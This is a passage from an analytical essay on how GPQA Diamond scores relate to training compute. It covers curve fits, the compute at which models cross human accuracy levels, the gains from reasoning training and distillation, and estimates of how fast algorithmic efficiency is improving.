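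"Without reasoning" is also an imprecise label. Many recent models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, and their reasoning training may affect their answers in both modes. Vals AI lists a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 81.6% without thinking and 76.5% with it. Either that gap is partly noise, or the model still wrote out much of its reasoning with thinking off.

### The position in late 2026

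The best models now score far above the human accuracy levels. In independent tests on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. A second setting of GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%. The order at the top means little, because a single run with a score this high has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On Vals AI's leaderboard, 21 entries are within four points of the top score.

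A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven questions wrong. About 4% of the worked solutions in *FindTheFlaws* failed its annotators' reliability check, which would correspond to roughly eight questions. The best models may therefore be missing mainly questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, although nobody has published a comparison of the questions they miss with those that failed the check.

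Vals AI has retired GPQA, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index of model intelligence on 4 September, calling GPQA an exceptional evaluation that models had saturated. The later version 5.0.1 of the index has nine tests and does not include GPQA. Artificial Analysis still publishes separate GPQA results, but new models will increasingly lack scores from several testers.

There appears to be no public training-compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model released in 2026. Guessing would be unsafe, because a newer model may not use more compute than an older one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5, which scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's GPQA test, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more than GPT-4.5, but that was only a forecast.

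For small open models, the parameter count alone can limit how much training compute they could plausibly have used. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 88.9% in Vals AI's test, more than 19 points above the recruited-expert level. With 27 billion parameters, it would have needed about 130 trillion pre-training tokens to match GPT-4's compute, more than eight times as many as Llama 3.1-405B used.

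## Fitting a curve and reading off the distance between the levels

The distance between the non-expert and expert levels, when measured from single models, depends on which pair is used. DeepSeek-V2 passed the non-expert level at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Kimi K2 passed the expert level at about 3 × 10²⁴, only about half an order of magnitude apart. Both models are unusually efficient. Kimi K2 also came out 14 months after DeepSeek-V2, so better training methods probably account for much of the difference in their scores.

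In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain why the best result at a given compute is a poor guide. The best of many scores tends to rise with the number of models tried, even if training methods stay the same. By the same reasoning, the least compute that reaches a human level tends to fall as developers release more models. A single outlier can also set the record. On BBH, another benchmark, one fine-tuned version of a small Llama model scored 83%, while the next best version scored 36%.

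Ordinary models also vary in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. After they allowed for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The distance between two crossings, each from one randomly chosen model, would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. Fitting a curve to many models averages out much of this variation.

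### Distances from Epoch AI's slope

Above 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI's trend rises about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, so dividing the gap between two human levels by 12 gives the distance between them in orders of magnitude:

| From 34% to | Gap in points | Orders of magnitude | Factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (expert level) | 31 | 2.6 | About 380 |
| 69.7% (recruited-expert level) | 35.7 | 3.0 | About 940 |
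| 74% (expert agreement rate) | 40 | 3.3 | About 2,200 |

The results table Epoch AI published with this trend has 20 models with both a score and a compute estimate. The oldest is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newest are two Llama 3.1 models from July 2024. None is a reasoning model, and none scored above 51%. All three upper levels are therefore above the range of these data, and the distances depend on the slope staying the same for at least another 14 points.

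The exact set of models used to fit the 12-point slope is unconfirmed. Denain mentions DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, which are newer than any model in the table, so the trend was probably fitted to a larger set.

### Predicted and observed crossings

A slope gives distances but not positions. To get positions, the line has to pass through some known point, such as Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The non-expert level is 17 points lower, so the line crosses it at

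3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10^(17/12) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same calculation gives the other predictions:

| Level | Predicted crossing (FLOP) | Least compute observed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V2) |
| 65% | 6 × 10²⁶ | About 3 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2) |
| 69.7% | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | About 3–6 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) |
| 74% | 3 × 10²⁷ | About 3–6 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) |

The line predicts the training compute for the non-expert level well, but its prediction for the expert level is about 190 times too high. At Kimi K2's compute, the line predicts a score of 38%, but the model scored 71.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, it predicts 39%, and the model scored 71.7%.

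Grok 3 is a fairer test of the slope because it had far more compute than Llama 3.1-405B and apparently answered without reasoning. The line predicts 64% for it, just short of the expert level, but it scored 74.2%. This error is much smaller, although Grok 3 was also seven months newer than the model that anchors the line.

Llama 3.1-405B scored well for its compute, so anchoring the line to it slightly understates the compute needed to reach each human accuracy level. If the line instead passed through the average of the table's 14 models with at least 10²⁴ FLOP, it would reach each level at 1.7 times as much compute, but the distances between the levels would stay the same.

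### A curve with a floor and a ceiling

A straight line eventually predicts scores below chance and above 100%. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, avoids both problems by levelling off at each end:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−β(*z* − *m*))).

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The midpoint, *m*, is the value of *z* at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for *z* gives the point at which the curve reaches a human level *a*:

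*z* = *m* + (1/β) × ln[(*a* − floor) ÷ (ceiling − *a*)].

The midpoint cancels out when one crossing is subtracted from the other, so the distance depends only on the floor, the ceiling and β.

As an example, with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a β of 1, the curve rises at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute when accuracy is 40%, which is close to the average for the 14 larger models. The logarithm is −1.99 at the non-expert level, 0.13 at the expert level, 0.39 at the recruited-expert level and 0.63 at the expert agreement rate. The distances from the non-expert level are therefore 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.6, 3.0 and 3.3 for the straight line. The sigmoid's distances are shorter because it steepens towards the middle, reaching almost 19 points per tenfold increase at 62.5% accuracy.

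When fitted to pass through Llama 3.1-405B, this sigmoid reaches the expert level at 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the recruited-expert level at 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It predicts 71% for Grok 3, three percentage points below the actual score. One newer model isn't enough to show that the sigmoid is right, but Grok 3's score is no reason to prefer the line.

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79, which gives another value for β. Using it for GPQA would make the distances to the two expert levels 2.7 and 3.0 orders of magnitude, nearly the same as the distances the straight line gives. MMLU-Pro is a different test, so this agreement only mildly supports the straight-line estimates.

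The ceiling is harder to estimate from the 2024 data, because no model with known compute had scored near it. With a ceiling of 75% and the same slope at 40% accuracy, the distance to the recruited-expert level would be 3.2 orders of magnitude instead of 2.4. With a ceiling of 60%, the curve would never reach either expert level. Later models have scored above 95%, which rules out such low ceilings, but a forecaster in July 2024 couldn't have ruled them out from the 2024 data.

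Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, warn that sigmoid-like growth is difficult to extrapolate. The exact shape of the curve matters less within the range of the data. Zhang and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a more flexible rising curve to Epoch AI's diamond scores, and the two fits were similar.

### Why the lower crossing is hard to place

The sigmoid is almost flat near its floor, so a small change in accuracy there corresponds to a large change in compute. In the worked example, accuracy rises about eight points per tenfold increase in compute at the non-expert level and about 19 at the expert level. The usual standard error for one run is 3.3 points. An error of that size in either direction makes the compute estimate uncertain over a more than sevenfold range at the non-expert level, but only a 2.3-fold range at the expert level.

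Uncertainty about the non-experts' accuracy has an even larger effect. If scientists from other fields would really score 28% on the diamond set, the lower crossing moves to a fifteenth of the compute, and the distance to the recruited-expert level grows from 2.4 to 3.6 orders of magnitude. With the straight-line fit, the same correction adds only half an order of magnitude.

The sigmoid never crosses a human line at 22%, the unconfirmed score that GPQA's own filtering pushed down, because it approaches 25% as compute shrinks but never goes below it. A straight line crosses 22% at 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but using it means assuming that less training makes a model worse than random guessing. DeepSeek LLM 67B, trained with 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, did score 21%, but probably because of bad luck or unreadable answers.

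Analysts sometimes estimate the floor from the data, as Zhang and colleagues do. On Epoch AI's table, the formatting failures of the two Yi models could then lower the estimated floor well below chance and produce a false crossing at 22%. Fixing the floor at 25% avoids this.

### How the choice of models changes the distance

The 20 models in Epoch AI's table are enough to show how much a fit depends on which models it includes. The slopes below come from ordinary least squares, which picks the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The scores for the two added models are from Epoch AI (DeepSeek-R1) and Vals AI (Grok 3).

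| Models in the fit | Points per tenfold increase | Distance from 34% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| All except the two Yi models | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| The 14 with at least 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Those 14 without Llama 3.1-405B | 0.4 | Over 80 |
| Those 14 plus DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| Those 14 plus Grok 3 | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| Five Llama models from Meta | 13.8 | 2.3 |

A distance of 80 orders of magnitude is absurd and shows only that the remaining 13 models have almost no trend. The fit to all 20 models looks much better, but part of its slope comes from the Yi models' formatting problems at the low-compute end. The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 18 points per tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a distance of 1.8 to 7.7 orders of magnitude.

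Leaving out small models often improves the fit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports steadier sigmoid fits without the earliest, low-compute part of training. In Epoch AI's table, leaving out the small models makes the fit worse, because the 14 larger models span only 1.6 orders of magnitude of compute. Over a range that short, differences in efficiency between models are large enough to hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues give a similar example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One group of models showed no trend because the models were too similar, but a more varied group showed one.

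Grok 3 triples the slope because it lies far to the right of every other model. Epoch AI may or may not have included it in the published trend, but adding it to the table gives a slope close to 12. Grok 3 also strongly influenced the analysis in *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Leaving out one model at a time showed that Grok 3 mattered a lot in one capability range, although the decline there was still steep without it.

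Models from one developer usually share data and methods, so compute should explain more of their differences in score. Compute explains 91% of the variation in scores among the five Llama models, compared with 38% among all 20 models and 10% among the 14 larger ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a similarly close fit within model families, using a general measure of ability drawn from several benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that a model's skill at predicting text tracks its abilities as long as the training data stay the same, which is more likely within a family.

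Restricting the fit to one model family leaves a very small sample. Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to OpenAI's GPT models but found too few data points to do the same for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. Models in the same family can also differ in ways other than compute. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B have the same estimated compute in Epoch AI's table, yet Llama 3.1-70B, released three months later, scored seven points higher. If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a seven-point gain is equivalent to almost four times as much compute.

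Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pre-training, with post-trained versions on a public leaderboard of open models. Post-training raised scores far less on GPQA than on mathematics or instruction-following. Across the benchmarks, though, larger models scored below smaller ones more often among base models, so a curve fitted to base models would be less reliable. It would also be hard to compare with Epoch AI's curve, which uses only post-trained models.

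An ordinary fit describes the average model at each level of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. For GPQA, that score was 42% at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten points above the straight line through Llama 3.1-405B. This kind of fit puts the point where models match non-expert accuracy below 10²⁴ FLOP. It is unconfirmed which GPQA set the leaderboard used, so the 42% figure may not apply exactly to diamond scores.

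Adding DeepSeek-R1 to the 14 larger models flattens the line, because R1 combines a high score with modest compute. A curve meant to measure how much extra pre-training improves scores should exclude reasoning models. Epoch AI leaves them out of its sigmoid for this reason, then uses the curve to express their improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. A chart of everything developers have achieved has to include them, but a single line fitted to both kinds of model has no clear meaning.

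### How closely benchmark scores follow compute

Compute predicts scores on some benchmarks much better than on others. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or fell as models improved. Their study relates scores to how well models predict text, which usually tracks performance more closely than compute does.

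GPQA scores seem to follow compute more closely than scores on some other tests. In one set of results for leading models, Zhang and colleagues saw a clear rise with compute on the diamond set but none on two mathematics tests. Even so, compute leaves a lot unexplained. In Mertens and colleagues' analysis of MMLU-Pro, it accounted for 32% of the variation between models, or 45% among ten major developers. For the very best models, it explained much more, 80–90% of performance.

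The multiple-choice format is one source of noise. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how accuracy is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to each option. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a strong positive correlation with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, and scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

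This happens because more training can also make a particular wrong answer more likely. A model can get better at a chemistry question and still choose the same wrong option, so its score doesn't change until the right answer becomes more likely than that option. Epoch AI has models write out their reasoning instead of comparing probabilities, so these percentages don't apply to its scores. But GPQA's wrong options could have a similar effect.

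### Signs of a bad fit

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the fitted line predicts. If the line captures everything except chance, the residuals should show no pattern by release date. In the fit to all 20 models, all seven released before April 2024 are below the line, by an average of five points. Of the 13 released from April onwards, 11 are on or above it, and one of the two exceptions is Yi-1.5-34B, which gave unreadable answers.

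If the two groups are fitted with separate lines that share a slope, the later group's line is eight points higher, equivalent to about six times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues found a comparable shift on MMLU-Pro, where matching the scores of models from late 2024 and early 2025 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the earliest period of their data. The shared slope for GPQA is 9.9 points per order of magnitude of compute, close to the original 10.8, so the distance between the human levels changes only from 2.9 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Release date therefore affects where the lines cross the human levels much more than how far apart those crossings are, at least over this one year.

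Zhang and colleagues found no such drift in the best GPQA scores on their leaderboard. When they fitted a boundary to one period, the share of models that fell below it in the next period was within two percentage points of the intended share. Their boundary also held for open models released up to March 2026. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's and Kimi K2's scores on the diamond set. The leaderboard's testing method may give models little chance to reason at length. If so, we can infer little from its stability about how reasoning models perform on Epoch AI's or Vals AI's version of the test.

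The other warning sign is a distance that changes sharply when one model is removed from the fit. Removing Llama 3.1-405B from the fit to all 20 models lowers the slope only from 10.8 to 9.6 points and lengthens the distance to the expert level from 2.9 to 3.2 orders of magnitude. Removing it from the fit to the 14 larger models leaves no trend. Anyone quoting a single distance should therefore list the models used in the fit and show the result with each one left out.

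## How post-training and reasoning disturb the compute axis

A point's horizontal position on the chart shows only how much arithmetic went into training. It leaves out the quality of the training text, any learning from another model, and the time the model spends reasoning before it answers. All three factors have raised GPQA scores since 2023 and explain much of why DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 score more than 30 points above the line fitted to older models.

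### Better data and tuning at the same compute

The two Llama 70B models from the previous section are the clearest case. Both used an estimated 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, but Llama 3-70B scored 38% on the diamond set and Llama 3.1-70B scored 45%.

The comparison has some weak points. Epoch AI shows how it calculated the older model's compute but not the newer one's, so it may have reused the older figure. It also ran the models through different hosting companies and with different values of top-p, a setting that limits a model to its more likely next words. The listed standard deviations, apparently between runs, are 3.7 points for the older model and 2.3 for the newer one. If each score came from a single run, a seven-point gap would be only about 1.6 times the combined standard deviation.

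Better training text and better post-training are the obvious candidates for what Meta changed between the two releases, but neither is confirmed. Extra tuning doesn't always help, and Hermes 2 Theta, Nous Research's retuned Llama 3-70B, scored 37%, a point below Meta's own version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved far more under the same name, from 45% for the February 2024 version to 58% for the September one. On the 12-point slope, a 13-point gain corresponds to a 12-fold increase in compute, but Google hasn't disclosed how much extra training it did.

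Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Alibaba's much newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. Developers have learned to use their compute on text that improves the skills people do test. This should matter a great deal for GPQA, since a training set rich in textbooks and worked problems resembles the exam more than a random sample of the web does.

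*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) tries to estimate the effect using nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about 600 times less to train. The post suggests a breakdown of 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 6× from cheaper chips. These figures are guesses by a self-described non-expert, and they concern a much weaker model than any on the GPQA chart. But they show how data could matter more than any change to the learning algorithm.

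### The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning causes a larger jump. It can raise a model's score by more than ten points while adding little to its training compute. The compute-equivalent gain expresses such a jump as the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Epoch AI estimates it in four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a sigmoid to them.
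2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was probably built on, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute at that point.
4. Divide that compute by the ordinary model's actual training compute.

On the diamond set, o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning effort) improves on GPT-4o by about as much as a 9× increase in training compute would. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the curve would reach o1-high's score at about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual increase in training compute was most likely under 20%.

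Epoch AI also applied the method to Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The assumption is plausible because Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The central estimate of the gain across GPQA and two mathematics tests is about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. But the gain varies by test. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times as high on one of the mathematics tests as on GPQA.

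Epoch AI couldn't do the same for Gemini, which had no compute figures, or for Llama, which had no clear reasoning model.

The paper calls several parts of its own method suspicious. The gain depends on how long the model reasons, so it isn't a fixed property of the training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain which models o1 and o3 were built on. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. When the gain is very large, the matching pre-training run may be impossible for lack of text.

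The fourth step adds a further problem because it divides by the ordinary model's actual compute, even if that model doesn't lie on the curve. If GPT-4o already scored above the curve for its family, the 9× would include that lead as well as the effect of reasoning.

Grok 3 provides a rough check on Epoch AI's factor of 9. It scored within a point of o1 in Vals AI's test, apparently without reasoning. Dividing its training compute of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵ gives 12, which is close to 9. But Kimi K2 came within two points of o1 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-4o's estimated compute. Matching o1 to Kimi K2 instead would give a gain below one, which makes no sense given how much o1 improved on GPT-4o. Differences in training methods between developers can outweigh the effect of reasoning, so Epoch AI tries to compare models within one family.

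### Why the same jump is worth 9× or 170×

OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4o and o1 are 50.6% and 77.3%, a rise of 26.7 points. On a line that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that rise is worth

10^(26.7 ÷ 12) ≈ 170

times as much compute. Epoch AI's answer for much the same jump is about 9.

The slope is in the exponent, so a modest difference in steepness changes the compute factor a lot. Doubling the slope to 24 points per tenfold increase in compute reduces the factor to its square root, about 13. For 26.7 points to correspond to a factor of 9, a curve has to rise about 28 points per tenfold increase.

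Part of the difference comes from the shape of the curve. The 12-point slope describes models that mostly scored between 30% and 51%, while the jump to o1 passes through the middle of the scale, where a sigmoid is steepest. On the example sigmoid from the previous section, the same jump corresponds to a factor of 31 in compute. Reducing that factor to 9 requires a β of about 1.6 instead of 1, so the GPT curve must also be steeper than the example if it has a similar floor and ceiling.

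The extra steepness probably comes from better data and better methods, which each new GPT model had in addition to more compute. A curve fitted to the whole family attributes all of the improvement to compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make its estimate of that gain too low.

The compute figures themselves may be the other reason. Epoch AI's figures for the later GPT models, which it apparently inferred from benchmark scores, run only from 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo to 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. If the sigmoid used these figures, which is unconfirmed, large differences in score fell within a threefold range of compute, which would make the curve very steep. The hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 starts at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Stretching the whole curve to put GPT-4.5 at that value would raise the gain from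 9× to about 30×.

DeepSeek's models have better compute figures. By DeepSeek's own measurements, reinforcement learning raised the score from 59.1% for V3 to 71.5% for R1, using roughly 18% more training compute. An equal gain along the straight line would take about 11 times the compute, and along the example sigmoid about 5 times. These two estimates are much closer here because the jump in score is smaller.

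A gain of "about ten" is therefore a reasonable summary only with a wide margin of error. The available curves support gains from about 5× to 170×. Most of that spread comes from the choice of curve, and only a little from uncertainty in the scores.

### Training or longer thinking

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor both in its training and in how much it writes before answering. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with extended thinking on or off. The gain over the predecessor with thinking off is the share due to training. Dividing the gain with thinking on by the gain with it off gives the share due to longer thinking. The shares were roughly equal, so a total gain of 10× would be about 3.2× from training multiplied by about 3.2× from longer thinking.

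Vals AI's scores show nearly the same split in percentage points. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about eight points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking adds about another eight.

But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the first eight points must come from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the token count by a further 10 to 20.

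Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, corrects for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, using Epoch AI's data. He plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and draws a trend line through the points. He then measures how far below the line Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls at its own token count. That gap is the benefit of training at a fixed answer length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

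| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA diamond set | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Training accounts for a larger share of the gain on GPQA than on either mathematics test. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points, the nine points from training are equivalent to a 5.6-fold increase, and the 15 points from longer thinking are equivalent to an 18-fold increase. But the longer thinking uses more than ten times as much computation per question.

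Ord's correction seems right. If 15 points come from 10 to 30 times as many tokens, each tenfold increase adds about 10 to 15 points, so two to three times as many tokens would add three to seven points. That would explain a large part of the improvement Epoch AI credited to training. His result still depends on the guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was developed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord points out that if Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, the benefit of reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

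The split doesn't show that 63% of the improvement was available without training. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only 5.5 points, about a fifth of o1's improvement. Voting is a crude use of extra computation, but the comparison suggests that a model has to learn to use a long chain of thought before the extra length helps much. The two contributions combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum, so any division between them depends on which one the analyst adds first.

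Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument, including that longer thinking often achieves a given improvement with less compute than further reinforcement learning. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. Newly possible tasks are hard to distinguish from improved performance on GPQA, because a model can always pick one of the four answers.

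OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored about ten points more than o1. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* says the company increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI interprets the tenfold increase in training as applying to the reasoning stage, not the whole training run, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Since both kinds of compute rose together, o3's score alone can't show which one produced the ten points.

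In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from several of OpenAI's charts that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. On the diamond set, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score, which fits this estimate if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. Ord inferred that tenfold difference, so the match is only weak support. Epoch AI objects that he reads the charts' slopes from a few points, and that better reinforcement-learning methods can more than double those slopes.

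### Small models and uncounted teachers

A distilled model, the student, can learn from worked solutions that it could not have produced without its teacher, and so can need far less training compute of its own. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. On a chart that ignores the teacher, DistilBERT would look more than 30 times as efficient, even though the teacher had to be trained first.

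DeepSeek built an early version of R1 on DeepSeek-V2.5, used that model's output in training V3, and then built the released R1 on V3. V3 counts as a non-reasoning model, but some of its 59.1% score may come from training on a reasoning model's output. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore probably understates how much reasoning training can raise scores.

Like Phi-4-reasoning, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra 253B learned from text that other models wrote. Its reasoning stage used about 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly 10²³ FLOP. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's warning that training on other models' text makes these compute figures hard to compare with o3's. If a stronger model has already worked out the reasoning, a model trained on its output needs much less trial and error.

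OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b may be another case, though it is unconfirmed whether it had a teacher. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses Epoch AI estimates of 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for this model and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for the larger gpt-oss-120b. At the smaller model's compute, the straight line through Llama 3.1-405B predicts a score of 29%. OpenAI reports 71.5% without tools, and Vals AI's lower score is still narrowly above the expert level. If the compute estimate is right, gpt-oss-20b passed the expert level with about a seventh of R1's training compute.

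OpenAI reports 80.1% for the larger model. The two models were released together, so most differences in method should cancel out. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored 8.6 points higher. That is about nine points per tenfold increase in compute, not far below the 12 points for older models. Two models can't establish a trend, but these results suggest that reasoning raised the whole curve by about 40 points and that extra training compute still improves scores.

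### How fast the compute for a fixed level falls

Better data, reasoning and distillation together reduce the compute needed to reach a given score each year. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months, a fall of nearly 3× a year. This estimate, the best known, covers only pre-training and uses data from 2012 to 2023.

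A newer analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much faster rate. It covers 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements from post-training. For each of several levels on Artificial Analysis's index, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to their compute over time. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year in a weighted average. Overall, the author expected a 20× fall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

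GPQA scores suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given level fell at a similar rate. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was about level with the non-experts at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 passed the same level 11 months later at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fall of about 28× a year. At the expert level, compute fell by about 37× a year between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and gpt-oss-20b in August.

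Those two calculations share the weaknesses of the larger analysis, and there are several:

- Each line rests on a handful of models. Epoch AI points out that one capability level gave a fall of 30,000× a year.
- The first model to reach a level may have been unusually wasteful. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month with similar GPQA scores, yet Claude's estimated compute was at least 4.6 times lower. Nobody would call that difference a month's progress.
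- Selecting the lowest compute at each level also selects the estimates that happen to be too low.
- The count omits teachers and test-time compute, so a developer can appear to save training compute by spending it elsewhere.
- Newer models may have had more practice on the kinds of questions that the tests contain.

The older estimate also has problems. It implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. In their experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3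 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

An estimate that assumes the same improvement at every scale can therefore attribute the effects of growing compute to new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes from this that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. It guesses that, apart from the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data, improvements to the learning algorithm have added up to about 10× since 2018.

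Epoch AI's review of the published estimates found error bars running from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess, counting post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The interval is more useful than the best guess, which the author admits might change from day to day.

Even the middle of that interval would seriously distort the GPQA chart. At 10× a year, two equally good models released a year apart would differ in compute by one order of magnitude, and the straight line puts the non-expert and expert levels only 2.6 orders of magnitude apart.

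### Ways to repair the axis

The simplest remedy is to leave out reasoning models. This keeps the axis close to its original meaning, because most of the remaining models used similar amounts of test-time compute. But it leaves very few models near the expert level, so the analyst may have to extrapolate. Later models without a long chain of thought, such as Kimi K2, do pass that level, but V3's history shows that a model without a reasoning mode can still have learned from a reasoning model.

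Fitting a separate curve for each release year would remove much of the drift in training methods, but a 10× gain in compute efficiency within a year would still leave the January and December models an order of magnitude apart in effective compute. The sample is also too small to split by year, since the fits in the previous section were already unstable with 14 models. Fitting a single slope with a different height for each period needs less data, but it assumes that new methods help equally at every scale. If they help large models more, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the shared slope will give the wrong distance between the human levels.

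A fuller count of training compute sounds more promising than it turns out to be. For DeepSeek-R1, it goes as follows:

| What the count includes | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus R1's reinforcement learning | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus DeepSeek-V2.5, on which V3's teacher was built | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| What the example sigmoid would require for R1's score | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

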